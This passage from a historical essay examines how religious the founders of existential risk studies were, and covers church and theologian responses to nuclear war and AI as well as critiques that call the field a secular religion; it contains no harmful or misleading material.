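No published survey seems to have asked existential risk researchers about religion. The closest evidence comes from two communities that overlap with them, effective altruists and users of the forum LessWrong. Several older surveys cover the disciplines from which the field recruited. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in the PhilPapers survey. The Pew Research Center polled members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and Edward Larson and Larry Witham surveyed members of the much more selective US National Academy of Sciences. Neil Gross and Solon Simmons surveyed American professors, including computer scientists.

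| Group | Year | Respondents | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users | 2023 | 558 | 91% atheist or agnostic; 6% theist |
| Effective altruists | 2022 | 3,567 | 80% atheist, agnostic or non-religious |
| Philosophers | 2020 | 1,785 | 67% accept or lean towards atheism; 19% theism |
| US physicists and astronomers (association members) | 2009 | 2,533 in all sciences | 29% believe in God; 14% in another higher power; 46% in neither |
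| US physicists and astronomers (academy members) | 1998 | About half of 517 approached in all sciences | 7.5% believe in a personal God |
| US computer science professors | 2006 | 1,417 in all fields | About 40% atheist or agnostic |

All these groups seem more secular than the American public. PRRI (2026), a polling institute that studies religion, found that 28% of Americans had no religious affiliation in 2025, up from 21% in 2013, and many unaffiliated people still believe in God.

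The surveys asked different questions, so only large gaps between groups mean much. Effective altruists appear to be about as secular as philosophers, since about a fifth of each group falls on the religious side. Effective altruists are clearly more secular than ordinary physicists and astronomers, but less so than the most eminent ones. Rees's unbelief was normal for a cosmologist of his rank, so his interest in extinction is not needed to explain it.

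LessWrong is different. About 56% of its respondents worked or studied in computing. Suppose those people were only as unbelieving as American computer science professors, and every other respondent was an atheist or agnostic. The total would be

0.565 × 40% + 0.435 × 100% ≈ 66%,

well short of the actual 91%. Occupation alone therefore cannot explain the forum's unbelief, if the professors are a fair comparison. They may not be. Gross and Simmons surveyed them 17 years earlier, and all of them worked in the United States, whereas the forum's median user was 29 and about half lived elsewhere.

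Even if the gap is real, the subject of extinction may not have caused it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, argued against religion in the essays that drew many of its early readers. In the 2023 survey, 28.5% of respondents said they had arrived through his Harry Potter fan fiction, which promotes scientific reasoning. About 60% said they grew up in a theist family, but only 6% described themselves as theist. People who had left religion, or were ready to, may have come for the arguments about reasoning and found the arguments about AI later.

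These communities are also not the same as the field. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that highly engaged effective altruists rate risks from AI higher than less engaged ones, who give more weight to climate change and global poverty. A figure for the whole movement thus includes many people with little interest in existential risk, and it leaves out the disaster researchers and climate scientists of the third wave. The researchers who wrote Jehn and colleagues' 1,105 documents would be a much better sample. Asking them about religion, along with colleagues of the same age, country and discipline, could settle the question.

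### Computer scientists and the 2023 statement

Most academic computer scientists had little to do with existential risk during the field's first two decades. That changed publicly on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the methods behind modern AI, both signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun did not sign and dismissed such fears.

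The signatories did not have to accept a theory of the far future or agree on how likely the danger was. In a survey later that year by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. By then, a concern once confined mainly to email lists and two or three institutes had become an ordinary, though contested, opinion among specialists. The specialists who joined in 2023 make computer science look more central to the field's origins than it was, because the programmers who worried about AI in 2000 were mostly outside the profession.

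### After the Oxford institute

On 16 April 2024 the University of Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, the first in the field. The institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the philosophy faculty to which it belonged. It said the faculty had stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Lack of money was not the obvious problem, since Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant in 2018 of up to about £13.4 million over three years, much of it conditional on successful hiring.

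Some press coverage linked the closure to a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. The email may have reduced sympathy for the institute, but the hiring freeze began more than two years before the apology. The public account of the closure comes mostly from the institute's side, since the faculty has said little in public.

Bostrom left the university, and Ord stayed to work on the governance of AI. Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's work on AI policy, had joined DeepMind earlier, in 2021, and the group he had built became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

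In 2026 no institute holds the position that Oxford's once did. The Cambridge centre continues as part of a larger institute for technology and humanity that the university set up in 2023. In their 2025 review, Sundaram and Mani listed 14 other university institutes that treat existential risk as one focus among several, 11 of them American. Their list of four university institutes mainly devoted to the subject still includes Oxford's, along with one at Kyoto and one at Peking, although they also wrote that no institute in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks.

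Outside universities, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters employ some of the most productive authors, and Riesgos Catastróficos Globales works on Latin American perspectives. AI companies, small non-profits and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do much of the technical work on AI. Many people there call their subject AI safety or security rather than existential risk, so estimates of the field's size depend on whether they are counted.

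## What religious thinkers and churches said, 1945 to 2026

Most of the people who built existential risk studies were not religious, but churches and religious thinkers warned about several of the same dangers, sometimes very early. These warnings show that people could see the dangers without giving up their faith. If the field's founders took their ideas from the warnings, its origins are less secular than its membership.

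### The churches and the bomb

In February 1943, while the Manhattan Project was still secret, Pope Pius XII spoke to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences about the energy that uranium releases when it splits. Two years before anyone had a bomb, he publicly warned that an explosive release of this energy could cause a dangerous catastrophe, both where it happened and for the whole planet. Physicists at Berkeley had privately asked only months earlier whether a bomb might ignite the air. The Pope was passing on what physicists had already written about uranium, and he did not explain how a global catastrophe could happen.

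After the war, religious leaders spoke mostly about the morality of using nuclear weapons. In 1946 a commission of American Protestant theologians, including Reinhold Niebuhr, called the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible". In 1957 Josei Toda, who led the Japanese Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai, told about 50,000 young followers that anyone who used nuclear weapons threatened humanity's right to live.

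Pope John XXIII published the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, and addressed it to all people of good will as well as to Catholics. He feared that an accident might start a war and that continued nuclear testing might endanger various forms of life on Earth. He wanted governments to reduce their stockpiles equally and simultaneously, ban nuclear weapons, and check one another's compliance. He also argued that public authority exists to serve the common good, which now included problems no single state could solve. The world therefore needed a public authority of its own, he wrote, set up by consent. Nick Bostrom argued similarly in 2002 that safety from extinction is a global public good that single governments will undersupply.

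In May 1983 the American Catholic bishops approved *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter on nuclear war, by 238 votes to 9. They wrote that theirs was the first generation since Genesis with the power to destroy God's creation. They applied the traditional criteria for a just war, which forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and force that does more harm than good. They saw no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war, however limited, and they rejected attacks on cities even in retaliation. They accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament.

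The bishops described the stakes in terms of extinction, but their argument does not depend on it. A war that killed 300 million people would fail their criteria just as surely as one that killed everyone. They did not need to ask how much worse the second war would be, a question Derek Parfit published a year after their letter.

Like most scientists of the period, the churches dealt with one danger at a time, and there is little sign that the field's founders learned from them. The influence we can trace went from scientists to the churches. In January 1984 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences convened a group of scientists, including Carl Sagan, who issued a statement called *Nuclear Winter: A Warning*. The Vatican lent its authority to a result that Sagan and his colleagues had published the month before.

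### Teilhard's guaranteed future

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, has a better claim to have influenced the field's ideas about superhuman intelligence. His superiors stopped him from publishing his philosophical work, so *The Phenomenon of Man* appeared only after his death in 1955. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition.

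Teilhard thought that evolution produces ever more complex beings, and that consciousness increases with complexity. In his account, matter gave rise to life, and life to thinking beings, whose minds now form a layer around the Earth that he called the noosphere. He expected communications and machines to bind these minds together increasingly tightly, and in a 1947 essay he included electronic calculators among those machines. He thought the minds would eventually converge on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

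In a 2008 article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the philosopher Eric Steinhart called Teilhard almost surely the first to discuss an acceleration of progress towards superhuman intelligence. Bostrom had named existential risk in the same journal six years earlier. Steinhart listed Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler among the later writers who had taken up Teilhard's work. Tipler borrowed Teilhard's term "Omega Point" for his own theory of the end of the universe.

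This makes Teilhard part of the background to transhumanism, but the argument about dangerous machines came to the field through I. J. Good, who built on Alan Turing's work, and Vernor Vinge, who built on Good's. Neither argument depends on the universe having a purpose. Teilhard also expected human minds to unite, whereas Good and Vinge described machines that might replace them.

Teilhard's view of extinction was the opposite of that held by the field's founders. He granted that cosmic collisions, plagues, wars and sterility were all possible in theory, but he thought humanity was irreplaceable in the plan of evolution and would therefore reach its goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". Readers could learn from him to expect a higher intelligence, but they had to reject his trust in the outcome before they could study how humanity might fail.

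### Jonas and Anders

Hans Jonas and Günther Anders were born into German Jewish families, studied under the philosopher Martin Heidegger and fled the Nazis in 1933. Both later wrote about the end of humanity, Jonas with a serious interest in God and Anders as an atheist.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that earlier moral philosophers had not needed to think about humanity's survival because nobody could affect it. Modern technology had changed that, so he proposed a new rule: act so that the effects of your action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Because people cannot predict the effects of powerful technologies, he wanted them to give forecasts of disaster more weight than forecasts of benefit. He thought people may gamble with their own lives but never with the existence of humanity.

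Jonas argued that we have a duty to make sure that there are human beings at all, because they are the only creatures we know of that can take responsibility for anything. He did not say that we owe this to future people, since in his view people who may never exist have no right to be born. Johann Frick later argued along similar lines that humanity has a value we should sustain, however many future lives there are. Jonas's rule covers every technology that could end humanity, and he published it 23 years before Bostrom's paper. Of the thinkers in this section, he came closest to treating existential risks as one class, although he did not set out to compare them or estimate their size.

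Jonas wanted his argument to stand without religion. He thought faith could provide a foundation for ethics, but that people cannot make themselves believe just because ethics needs a foundation. His theology nevertheless fits his ethics closely. His mother had been murdered at Auschwitz, and in a 1984 lecture, "The Concept of God after Auschwitz", he described a God who had given up all power to intervene in the world. He adapted this from the Jewish mystical idea that God withdrew to make room for creation. Such a God cannot save humanity from itself, so extinction is possible and only people can prevent it. Jonas's religious background may well explain why he felt the problem so strongly, even though his argument does not rely on it.

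The Oxford transhumanists probably learned little from Jonas. He distrusted utopian hopes for technology, and his best-known American admirer was Leon Kass, a leading opponent of human enhancement. Bostrom named Kass as an opponent in a 2005 paper defending posthuman dignity. Jonas's rule that no one may ever gamble with humanity also gives little help when every option is risky, because it forbids both building and banning a technology if each carries some chance of extinction.

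Anders used far more religious language than Jonas did. He called nuclear war a "naked apocalypse", an end of the world with no kingdom of God to follow. *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, by a Catholic priest, quotes him on the *potestas annihilationis*, the power to reduce things to nothing. People had now acquired this power, which is the opposite of the power Christians attribute to God, to create the world out of nothing.

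Anders thought people ignored this power because they can make much more than they can imagine. An engineer can help build a bomb that kills a million people, but nobody can picture or mourn a million deaths. He illustrated the remedy by retelling the story of Noah. Nobody listens to Noah's warnings, so he puts on mourning clothes and tells the crowd that he is grieving for everyone who will die tomorrow. That evening, people offer to help build the ark so that his grief will prove mistaken. In the Bible, God sends the flood and decides who survives, but in Anders's version survival depends on people acting on the warning.

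So Anders made a secular argument in biblical language. Few of the field's English-speaking founders can have read much of him, because most of his major work remained untranslated from German for decades. Émile Torres has since given both men a prominent place in the history of the idea of extinction, but a historian's rediscovery does not make them sources for the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge.

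### Leslie's divine minds

Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic acknowledged John Leslie's influence on them, which distinguishes him from the others. He was also a philosopher of religion, with an unusual view of God.

Leslie argued that the world exists because it is good that it should. In his view, an ethical need can create things without anyone acting on it, and this need may be called God. In *Infinite Minds* (2001), he argued that the ethical need is for an infinite number of divine minds, each thinking about everything worth thinking about, and that our universe is a pattern within one mind's thoughts. This is a form of pantheism, the belief that God and the world are the same thing, and Leslie compared it to Spinoza's philosophy.

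Leslie's metaphysics is an odd basis for worrying about extinction, because if infinitely many divine minds already contain everything good, the loss of humanity hardly seems to reduce the total. Leslie did not conclude that extinction was no cause for concern, and neither his survey of threats nor his version of the doomsday argument depends on his metaphysics.

He is therefore the best counterexample to the claim that the founders were all secular people, though his case does little to show that their ideas were religious. His belief in God also came from philosophical argument, not from scripture or a church.

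### Templeton money in Cambridge

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a funder with religious interests, helped pay for the Cambridge centre's early work. The investor John Templeton, a Presbyterian, set it up as one of three charities that support research on religion, science and what he considered the big questions. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write in *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats* that its grant made possible the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk and several papers in the journal issue that followed, but they don't give the amount. The Future of Life Institute, which has no religious purpose, added a smaller grant for the conference.

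The papers that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe show no sign that the foundation's religious interests shaped the research. They present no theology, and their subjects are supervolcanoes, failing ecosystems, geoengineering, chemical weapons, resilient cities and the representation of future generations in Parliament. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's aim for the conference was to bring in more disciplines. They also state that the opinions are the authors' own, but this is weak evidence of independence because grant holders generally have to include such a statement.

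A foundation can influence a field just by choosing which projects to support, without changing what the researchers write. But a secular institute also funded the same conference, so the choice does not look distinctively religious. The grant is evidence against the idea that only secular money built the field, but it is not evidence that anyone in Cambridge reasoned from religious premises.

### If Christ returns to the living

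The churches could warn about nuclear war without deciding whether it might kill everyone. The creeds pose a difficulty for Christians who take extinction seriously. Those who recite the Nicene Creed affirm that Christ will come again to judge the living and the dead. If this means some people must still be alive when he comes, humanity cannot die out first.

Peter Wyg, the priest who quoted Anders, tried to answer this in an essay on a forum for effective altruists. He argues that earlier generations could not affect whether the species survived, so believers could only trust God about it. Now that people can affect it, trust has to go together with responsibility, just as people who trust God with their health still look after themselves. He points out that Jesus first told his disciples to take no purse or bag on their journeys, but later told them to bring both.

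Wyg then argues that God has not fixed the date of the end. He follows the biblical scholar Christopher Hays and colleagues, who hold that it depends partly on what people do. Many early Christians thought so too. Tertullian prayed for the end to be delayed, and Justin Martyr wrote that God was holding back the destruction of the world for the sake of the Christians in it. If people's response to God can hasten or delay the end, it does not follow that God will end history in time to save them from their own bombs, and Wyg refuses to rely on the second coming for that. He thinks humanity, like an individual, can fail to live out the life God intended.

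A commenter raised Catholic who had left the faith replied that Christianity cannot absorb this idea and remain Christian. St Paul wrote of believers "who are alive, who are left" when Christ returns, and Christ promised that the gates of Hades would not prevail against his church. The commenter added that people became aware of extinction through secular science and ethics, after belief in God had weakened.

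Another reader saw no real conflict. He or she argued that someone can be certain of finishing a comment and still have to write it, so a prophecy that humanity will survive may come true because people worked for it. The first commenter objected that this leaves God with nothing to do, whereas Christians believe that God acts in the world. Wyg answered that providence works through human freedom, including the freedom to fail. He noted that people of profound faith look both ways before crossing the street, and he applied the same reasoning to the human species.

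The commenter found a gap in the comparison. According to Scripture, some individuals will be lost, so theologians have to explain how that fits with God's hopes for them. But Scripture does not teach that humanity may be lost before Christ returns, and seems to promise that it won't be. Judas may be a closer parallel, since Christ foretold his betrayal and theologians still ask whether he could have refused.

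The plain wording of the creed favours the commenter, but it requires only that some people be alive, and a few thousand survivors in a ruined world would be enough. A Christian who accepts the strictest reading can still expect a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which Bostrom also counts as an existential catastrophe. The creed excludes only the deaths of the last survivors, the part of the loss that Parfit thought mattered most.

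At least one theologian had accepted even that possibility long before Wyg. In a 1982 address to the American Academy of Religion, Gordon Kaufman of Harvard, an ordained Mennonite minister, argued that a nuclear war would be an end to history caused entirely by humans and would fulfil no purpose of God's. He thought that trusting God to prevent it encouraged people to be irresponsible, and he concluded that theologians had to rethink their idea of God's power. Kaufman's example shows that a Christian thinker could accept the idea of extinction, but the commenter was right about what this required, because Kaufman had to revise a central doctrine.

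### A Thomist case for prevention

Stefan Riedener's 2021 paper on Thomas Aquinas takes a more traditional approach. Riedener starts with the familiar utilitarian case, which is based on the number of future lives.

Riedener argues that a follower of Aquinas should also consider prevention extremely important, for three reasons that don't depend on that number. By destroying itself, humanity would fall short of its own perfection, be guilty of hubris, and make the universe as a whole worse.

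Each reason has roots in Aquinas's thought. He held that every kind of thing has an end that completes it, and that for human beings this end is to know and love God. He condemned suicide partly because he saw life as God's gift and believed that only God may decide when it ends. He also thought that the universe was better for containing many different kinds of being, and that humans, who have both bodies and intellects, fill a place in it that no other creature does.

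Riedener then rejects three excuses for doing nothing: that God will not let extinction happen, that nobody would intend it, and that it is not imminent. Aquinas's writings support his rejection of the first two. Aquinas taught that people who rely on God's help when they could act for themselves are guilty of tempting God. He also wrote that someone who fails to remove a danger they ought to have removed is in a sense guilty of the death it causes.

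Riedener's case is narrower than Bostrom's. It mainly concerns extinction that people cause themselves and that leaves no other intelligent beings to take their place, since dying in an asteroid impact involves no hubris and conscious machines might still be able to know God. Riedener also has to assume that humanity can act, and do wrong, as a single agent. But the argument still shows that believers need neither utilitarianism nor a posthuman future to give prevention a high priority. Like Wyg, Riedener was responding to a field that already existed.

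### Rome and artificial intelligence

The Catholic Church began to discuss AI regularly in the late 2010s. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences held a workshop on AI's power and limits in 2016 and a conference on robotics, AI and humanity in May 2019. That September, Pope Francis told technology executives and scholars at another Vatican conference that progress which harmed the common good would lead back to "a form of barbarism". In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM and others signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which sets out principles such as transparency, inclusion and impartiality. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined in 2023. The principles cover how people should design and use AI, but don't address whether it could cause human extinction.

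Francis came closer to that question in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, where he wrote that some of the options technology offers may put our survival at risk. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI by two Vatican departments, is more explicit. It attributes the concern about "existential risk" to "some AI researchers" and calls for serious attention to it, but describes the misuse of AI by malicious people as more immediate and pressing.

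The note also describes a different path to extinction from the one Good and Bostrom described. In the note, the danger comes from autonomous weapons, because machines that can kill precisely are a small step from machines that can destroy on a large scale. Good and Bostrom worried about a machine that need not be a weapon. The note does share the field's view that technology both helps and endangers, and it quotes John Paul II's remark that people could now turn the world into a garden or a pile of rubble. Believers evidently held this view as readily as unbelievers did, so it cannot explain why secular scholars were the ones who built the field.

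In May 2025 the American evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump about the dangers of uncontrolled AI. In October Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised the Vatican on AI, signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, one of the existential risk field's own institutions. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

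Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is about AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its subject as "safeguarding the human person" and says Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on workers' rights and employers' duties during the Industrial Revolution. Fortune (2026) reports that Leo XIV thinks AI raises the same questions again.

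War is the other main theme. In 1983 the American bishops used just war criteria to condemn nuclear attacks, but Fortune reports that Leo declared just war theory itself "outdated" because of advances in weapons. At the launch on 25 May, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI must be "disarmed", meaning freed from the thinking that makes it an instrument of "domination, exclusion and death", and that like nuclear energy it must serve everyone. According to OSV News' *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026), he also spoke of weapons almost beyond human control, and of algorithms that use biased data to deny people healthcare, jobs and security. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction can still take all of these dangers to people's lives and rights seriously.

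Leo presented his encyclical himself, which popes do not usually do, alongside Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pope Leo XIV Demands Disarmament of AI, Renounces Just War Doctrine* (2026) quotes Olah's warning of a "race to the bottom" without ethical limits. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Trump administration over the military use of its technology, so the company had an interest in the Pope's message about weapons as well as safety. PauseAI, a secular campaign group, took up a phrase from the speech in *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, which called on readers to demand a pause in AI development and sign the statement on superintelligence.

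### Who warned first

By September 2026 people were widely debating a pause in AI development. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, an article for the Jesuit magazine *America*, says Leo had talked about one long before. Leo may have done so long before the September controversy, but he became pope only in May 2025, and others had made similar proposals by then. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and in 2000 Bill Joy urged scientists to give up some research altogether.

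The Vatican warned of human extinction from AI later than the AI companies did. I. J. Good had raised the danger in 1959, Sam Altman did so in early 2015, and the heads of three leading AI companies followed in May 2023. The Vatican's note appeared in 2025 and credited researchers with the idea.

The claim holds up better for autonomous weapons. The Holy See's representative argued against them at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014, three years before the heads of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies wrote to the United Nations about the danger. But the computer scientist Noel Sharkey had been warning the public about robots that decide whom to kill since 2007.

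## Is the field a religion in secular form?

Churches and theologians had little direct influence on existential risk studies, but religion could have entered the field another way. Some critics think its unbelieving founders retold an old story about the end of the world, with machines in the place of God. This is a version of the secularisation thesis, and the full argument has three premises:

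1. The field's ideas resemble apocalyptic ones.
2. The resemblance exists because the field inherited those ideas from religion.
3. Ideas inherited from religion in this way are suspect.

Anyone who accepts all three claims has a reason to discount the warnings. Many critics argue only that the field resembles religion or descends from it, so a person can agree with them and still worry about extinction.

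### From Noble to TESCREAL

The historian David Noble made the broadest claim of religious inheritance in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). In his account, medieval monks and scholars came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. Noble traced this hope through Francis Bacon and the Freemasons to the people who developed nuclear weapons, spacecraft, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. He thought engineers who seek transcendence neglect ordinary human needs. Some of the people he described were devout, which makes the inheritance easier to believe in their cases, but he wrote much more about hopes for technology than about fears of it.

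Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied popular books about robots, above all those by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci found all three in the robot books. The writers complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect machines to surpass humans soon, and people to copy their minds into machines, live for ever in a virtual world and bring back the dead as simulations. Nearly all of them reject God, but they trust evolution and technical progress to guarantee the outcome, as believers trust God's plan. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) attributes such beliefs to the apocalyptic ideas that pervade Western culture.

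The doctrine Geraci describes is hopeful. In a later book, excerpted by ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he uses "apocalyptic" only for endings that lead to a new and better world. That excludes a plain prediction that everyone will die, so his argument applies far more to Kurzweil than to the people who warn about machines.

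Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, and Émile Torres, the historian of human extinction, introduced the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres regard these as one overlapping bundle of beliefs behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match people across a wide range of tasks. Their joint paper is mainly about eugenics rather than religion. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the paper as tracing the goal of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that eugenics had been her main interest. Torres said that AI "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone,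 and accelerationists, who think this unlikely, want the same future of digital minds, immortality and space settlement.

Torres makes the claim about religion more than Gebru does. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion", comparing the singularity to the Rapture, in which Christ takes believers up to heaven, and freezing the dead for later revival to the resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, thinks the bundle is more influential than most of the world's religions. Torres speaks partly from experience, having grown up evangelical and left for transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". Ten years earlier, Torres had seen the field as opposed to religion. Torres's article in The Humanist, *New Atheism, Meet Existential Risk Studies* (2016), argued that research on existential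 risk strengthened the case against religion, because apocalyptic believers might use new technology to bring about the end they hoped for.

Other recent critics also group both sides of the AI debate together. *Conjuring the End* (2025), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds end-time stories in both camps and adds that both have money at stake in AI. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) comes closest to the complete argument. Thelot divides end-time stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Fears about superintelligence fit these stages, with the researcher who makes the machine safe as the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

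Thelot's stages are too broad. One of Thelot's own examples of a secular rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. In 2022, as practice for such a rescue, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. If the stages cover planetary defence, we can't use them to tell a fantasy from a sensible precaution. Thelot also combines the views of people who disagree with one another, since the prophecy and the utopia come mostly from optimists and the threat to survival mostly from pessimists.

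The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan makes a similar objection to Gebru and Torres's acronym in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan told Religion News Service that the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the acronym highly polemical and complains that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. The acronym also leaves out most of the disaster scholars, climate scientists and nuclear specialists who study catastrophe without any interest in digital minds.

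### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

The dispute behind these claims is older than most of the field. In the mid-twentieth century, several scholars explained Nazism and communism as religious hopes in political form. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith extended this explanation to his readers' own faith in progress, which he argued was Christian hope without God. He thought Jews and Christians had taught Europeans to see history as moving towards a goal, and that modern people kept this view after they stopped believing in God. *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought* (Jones 2022) quotes Löwith's conclusion that believers in progress are "still Jews and Christians", however little they think of themselves that way.

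If Löwith was right, modern thinkers did not make the fresh start they claimed. Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that belief in progress is structured differently from Christian belief about the end. Christians expect the end to come from outside history, while people who believe in progress take something already happening, such as the growth of knowledge, and extend it into the future.

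Blumenberg explained the similarity by what he called reoccupation. Christianity taught people to ask what history as a whole is for and how it will end. The promised end kept failing to arrive, and people gradually came to see history as something they made themselves, through discoveries and inventions. This gave them a modest and reasonable idea of progress. But they no longer had an answer to the old question about history's purpose, and they stretched the idea of progress further than was reasonable to answer it. On this view, modern people took the question from religion but found their own answer.

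Blumenberg's account fits most existential risk research better than Löwith's. The question of what will finally become of humanity has a Christian history, but the answer that a war or a virus might kill everyone, and that nobody knows whether it will, does not come from the Bible. The intelligence explosion is harder to classify. I. J. Good argued for it by extending ordinary engineering one step at a time, which is how Blumenberg says believers in progress reason. But those steps lead to a sudden break, after which Vernor Vinge expected the human era to end. That looks more like Christian teaching about the last days.

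Blumenberg also complained that people use the word "secularisation" as a weapon. Calling an opponent's view religious suggests that it is irrational and that the opponent is hiding something. The AI debate supports his complaint. Torres counts the accelerationists as members of the secular religion. Andreessen, a leading accelerationist, used the phrase "apocalypse cult" about the doomers in April 2026, after someone threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Opponents of climate policy also call climate scientists fanatics, though temperature measurements have confirmed the warming.

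### Moynihan's second thoughts

Thomas Moynihan argues in his history of the idea of extinction that extinction is distinct from religious apocalypse, because an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, while extinction ends it. Calling a prediction of extinction apocalyptic therefore misses what is most frightening about extinction.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan keeps the distinction but no longer thinks it settles the matter. He now believes that traces of the older idea can "subtly contaminate" the newer one, and suspects that he overreached in this way when he ended his book with thoughts about intellect triumphing over nature. Like Blumenberg, he thinks the problem arises when people use a sound idea to satisfy an expectation that religion created but did not fulfill.

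He gives several examples from discussions of superintelligence. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham distinguished what God has chosen to do from everything God could do, and worried about an unconstrained mind. AI researchers similarly distinguish a superintelligence that shares human values from one that does not. Theologians also held that a universe full of life is better than an empty one and assumed that God had filled it, while some longtermists hope that people or machines will fill it. Some people also seem to expect a safe superintelligence to answer every question correctly and so bring history to a happy end, much as Christians expected a thousand years of peace.

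These parallels differ in strength. Anybody who thinks carefully about a mind far more powerful than ours will ask what might restrain it, even if they have never heard of Ockham. The hope of filling the universe with minds follows from counting future happiness, as Bostrom did in 2003, though its religious history may explain why it moves people so much. The expectation of a final answer is the most suspicious. Nothing in the engineering implies that a cleverer machine would end disagreement about how to live, so the belief needs another explanation, and religious habit is a good candidate. Moynihan still considers the risks very real, and wants to make the world "survivable rather than solved".

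### Five features and three texts

General statements about "the field" hide large differences between its texts. The table compares them on five features typical of religious apocalypses: the end is certain, it is near, a superhuman agent brings it about, a chosen group is saved, and everyone finally gets what they deserve. The Book of Revelation has all five. A clear match scores 1 and a partial match scores ½.

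| Feature | Russell-Einstein Manifesto (1955) | Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) | Kurzweil's singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | No: people can prevent the war | No: a subjective chance of at least 25% | Yes: a law of accelerating returns makes it inevitable |
| Imminence | Partly: urgent, but with no date | Partly: new technologies, but no date | Yes: 2045 |
| Superhuman agent | No | Partly: superintelligence is one danger among many | Yes: machines, and people who merge with them |
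| Saved group | No: everyone is in danger together | No | Partly: people who live long enough |
| Final justice | No | No | No: people escape death, but nobody judges them |
| Total | ½ | 1 | 3½ |

Some of these scores are debatable, but no reasonable change would bring Kurzweil close to the manifesto. The manifesto's "new Paradise" depends on people choosing peace. Bostrom would score higher on Geraci's three elements, because his paper treats failure to reach a posthuman condition as a catastrophe, and posthumans have something like the transformed bodies in the apocalyptic texts. The manifesto would still score zero on a new heavenly world and on new bodies.

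Kurzweil's score shows why people compare the singularity to a religion, and he partly invites the comparison. Geraci quotes him describing his work as a "spiritual quest" and notes that he has written of the need for a new religion. But the score does not show that he is wrong. If seismologists detect a large undersea earthquake and warn people on the coast that a wave will arrive in 20 minutes, their warning scores 3, almost as much as the singularity, because it is certain and imminent and saves the people who heed it. Kurzweil has also long predicted machines with human-level intelligence by 2029. That date looked extravagant when he first gave it but no longer does, which weakens the case for dismissing the prediction because it resembles a religious one.

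### Where the resemblance comes from

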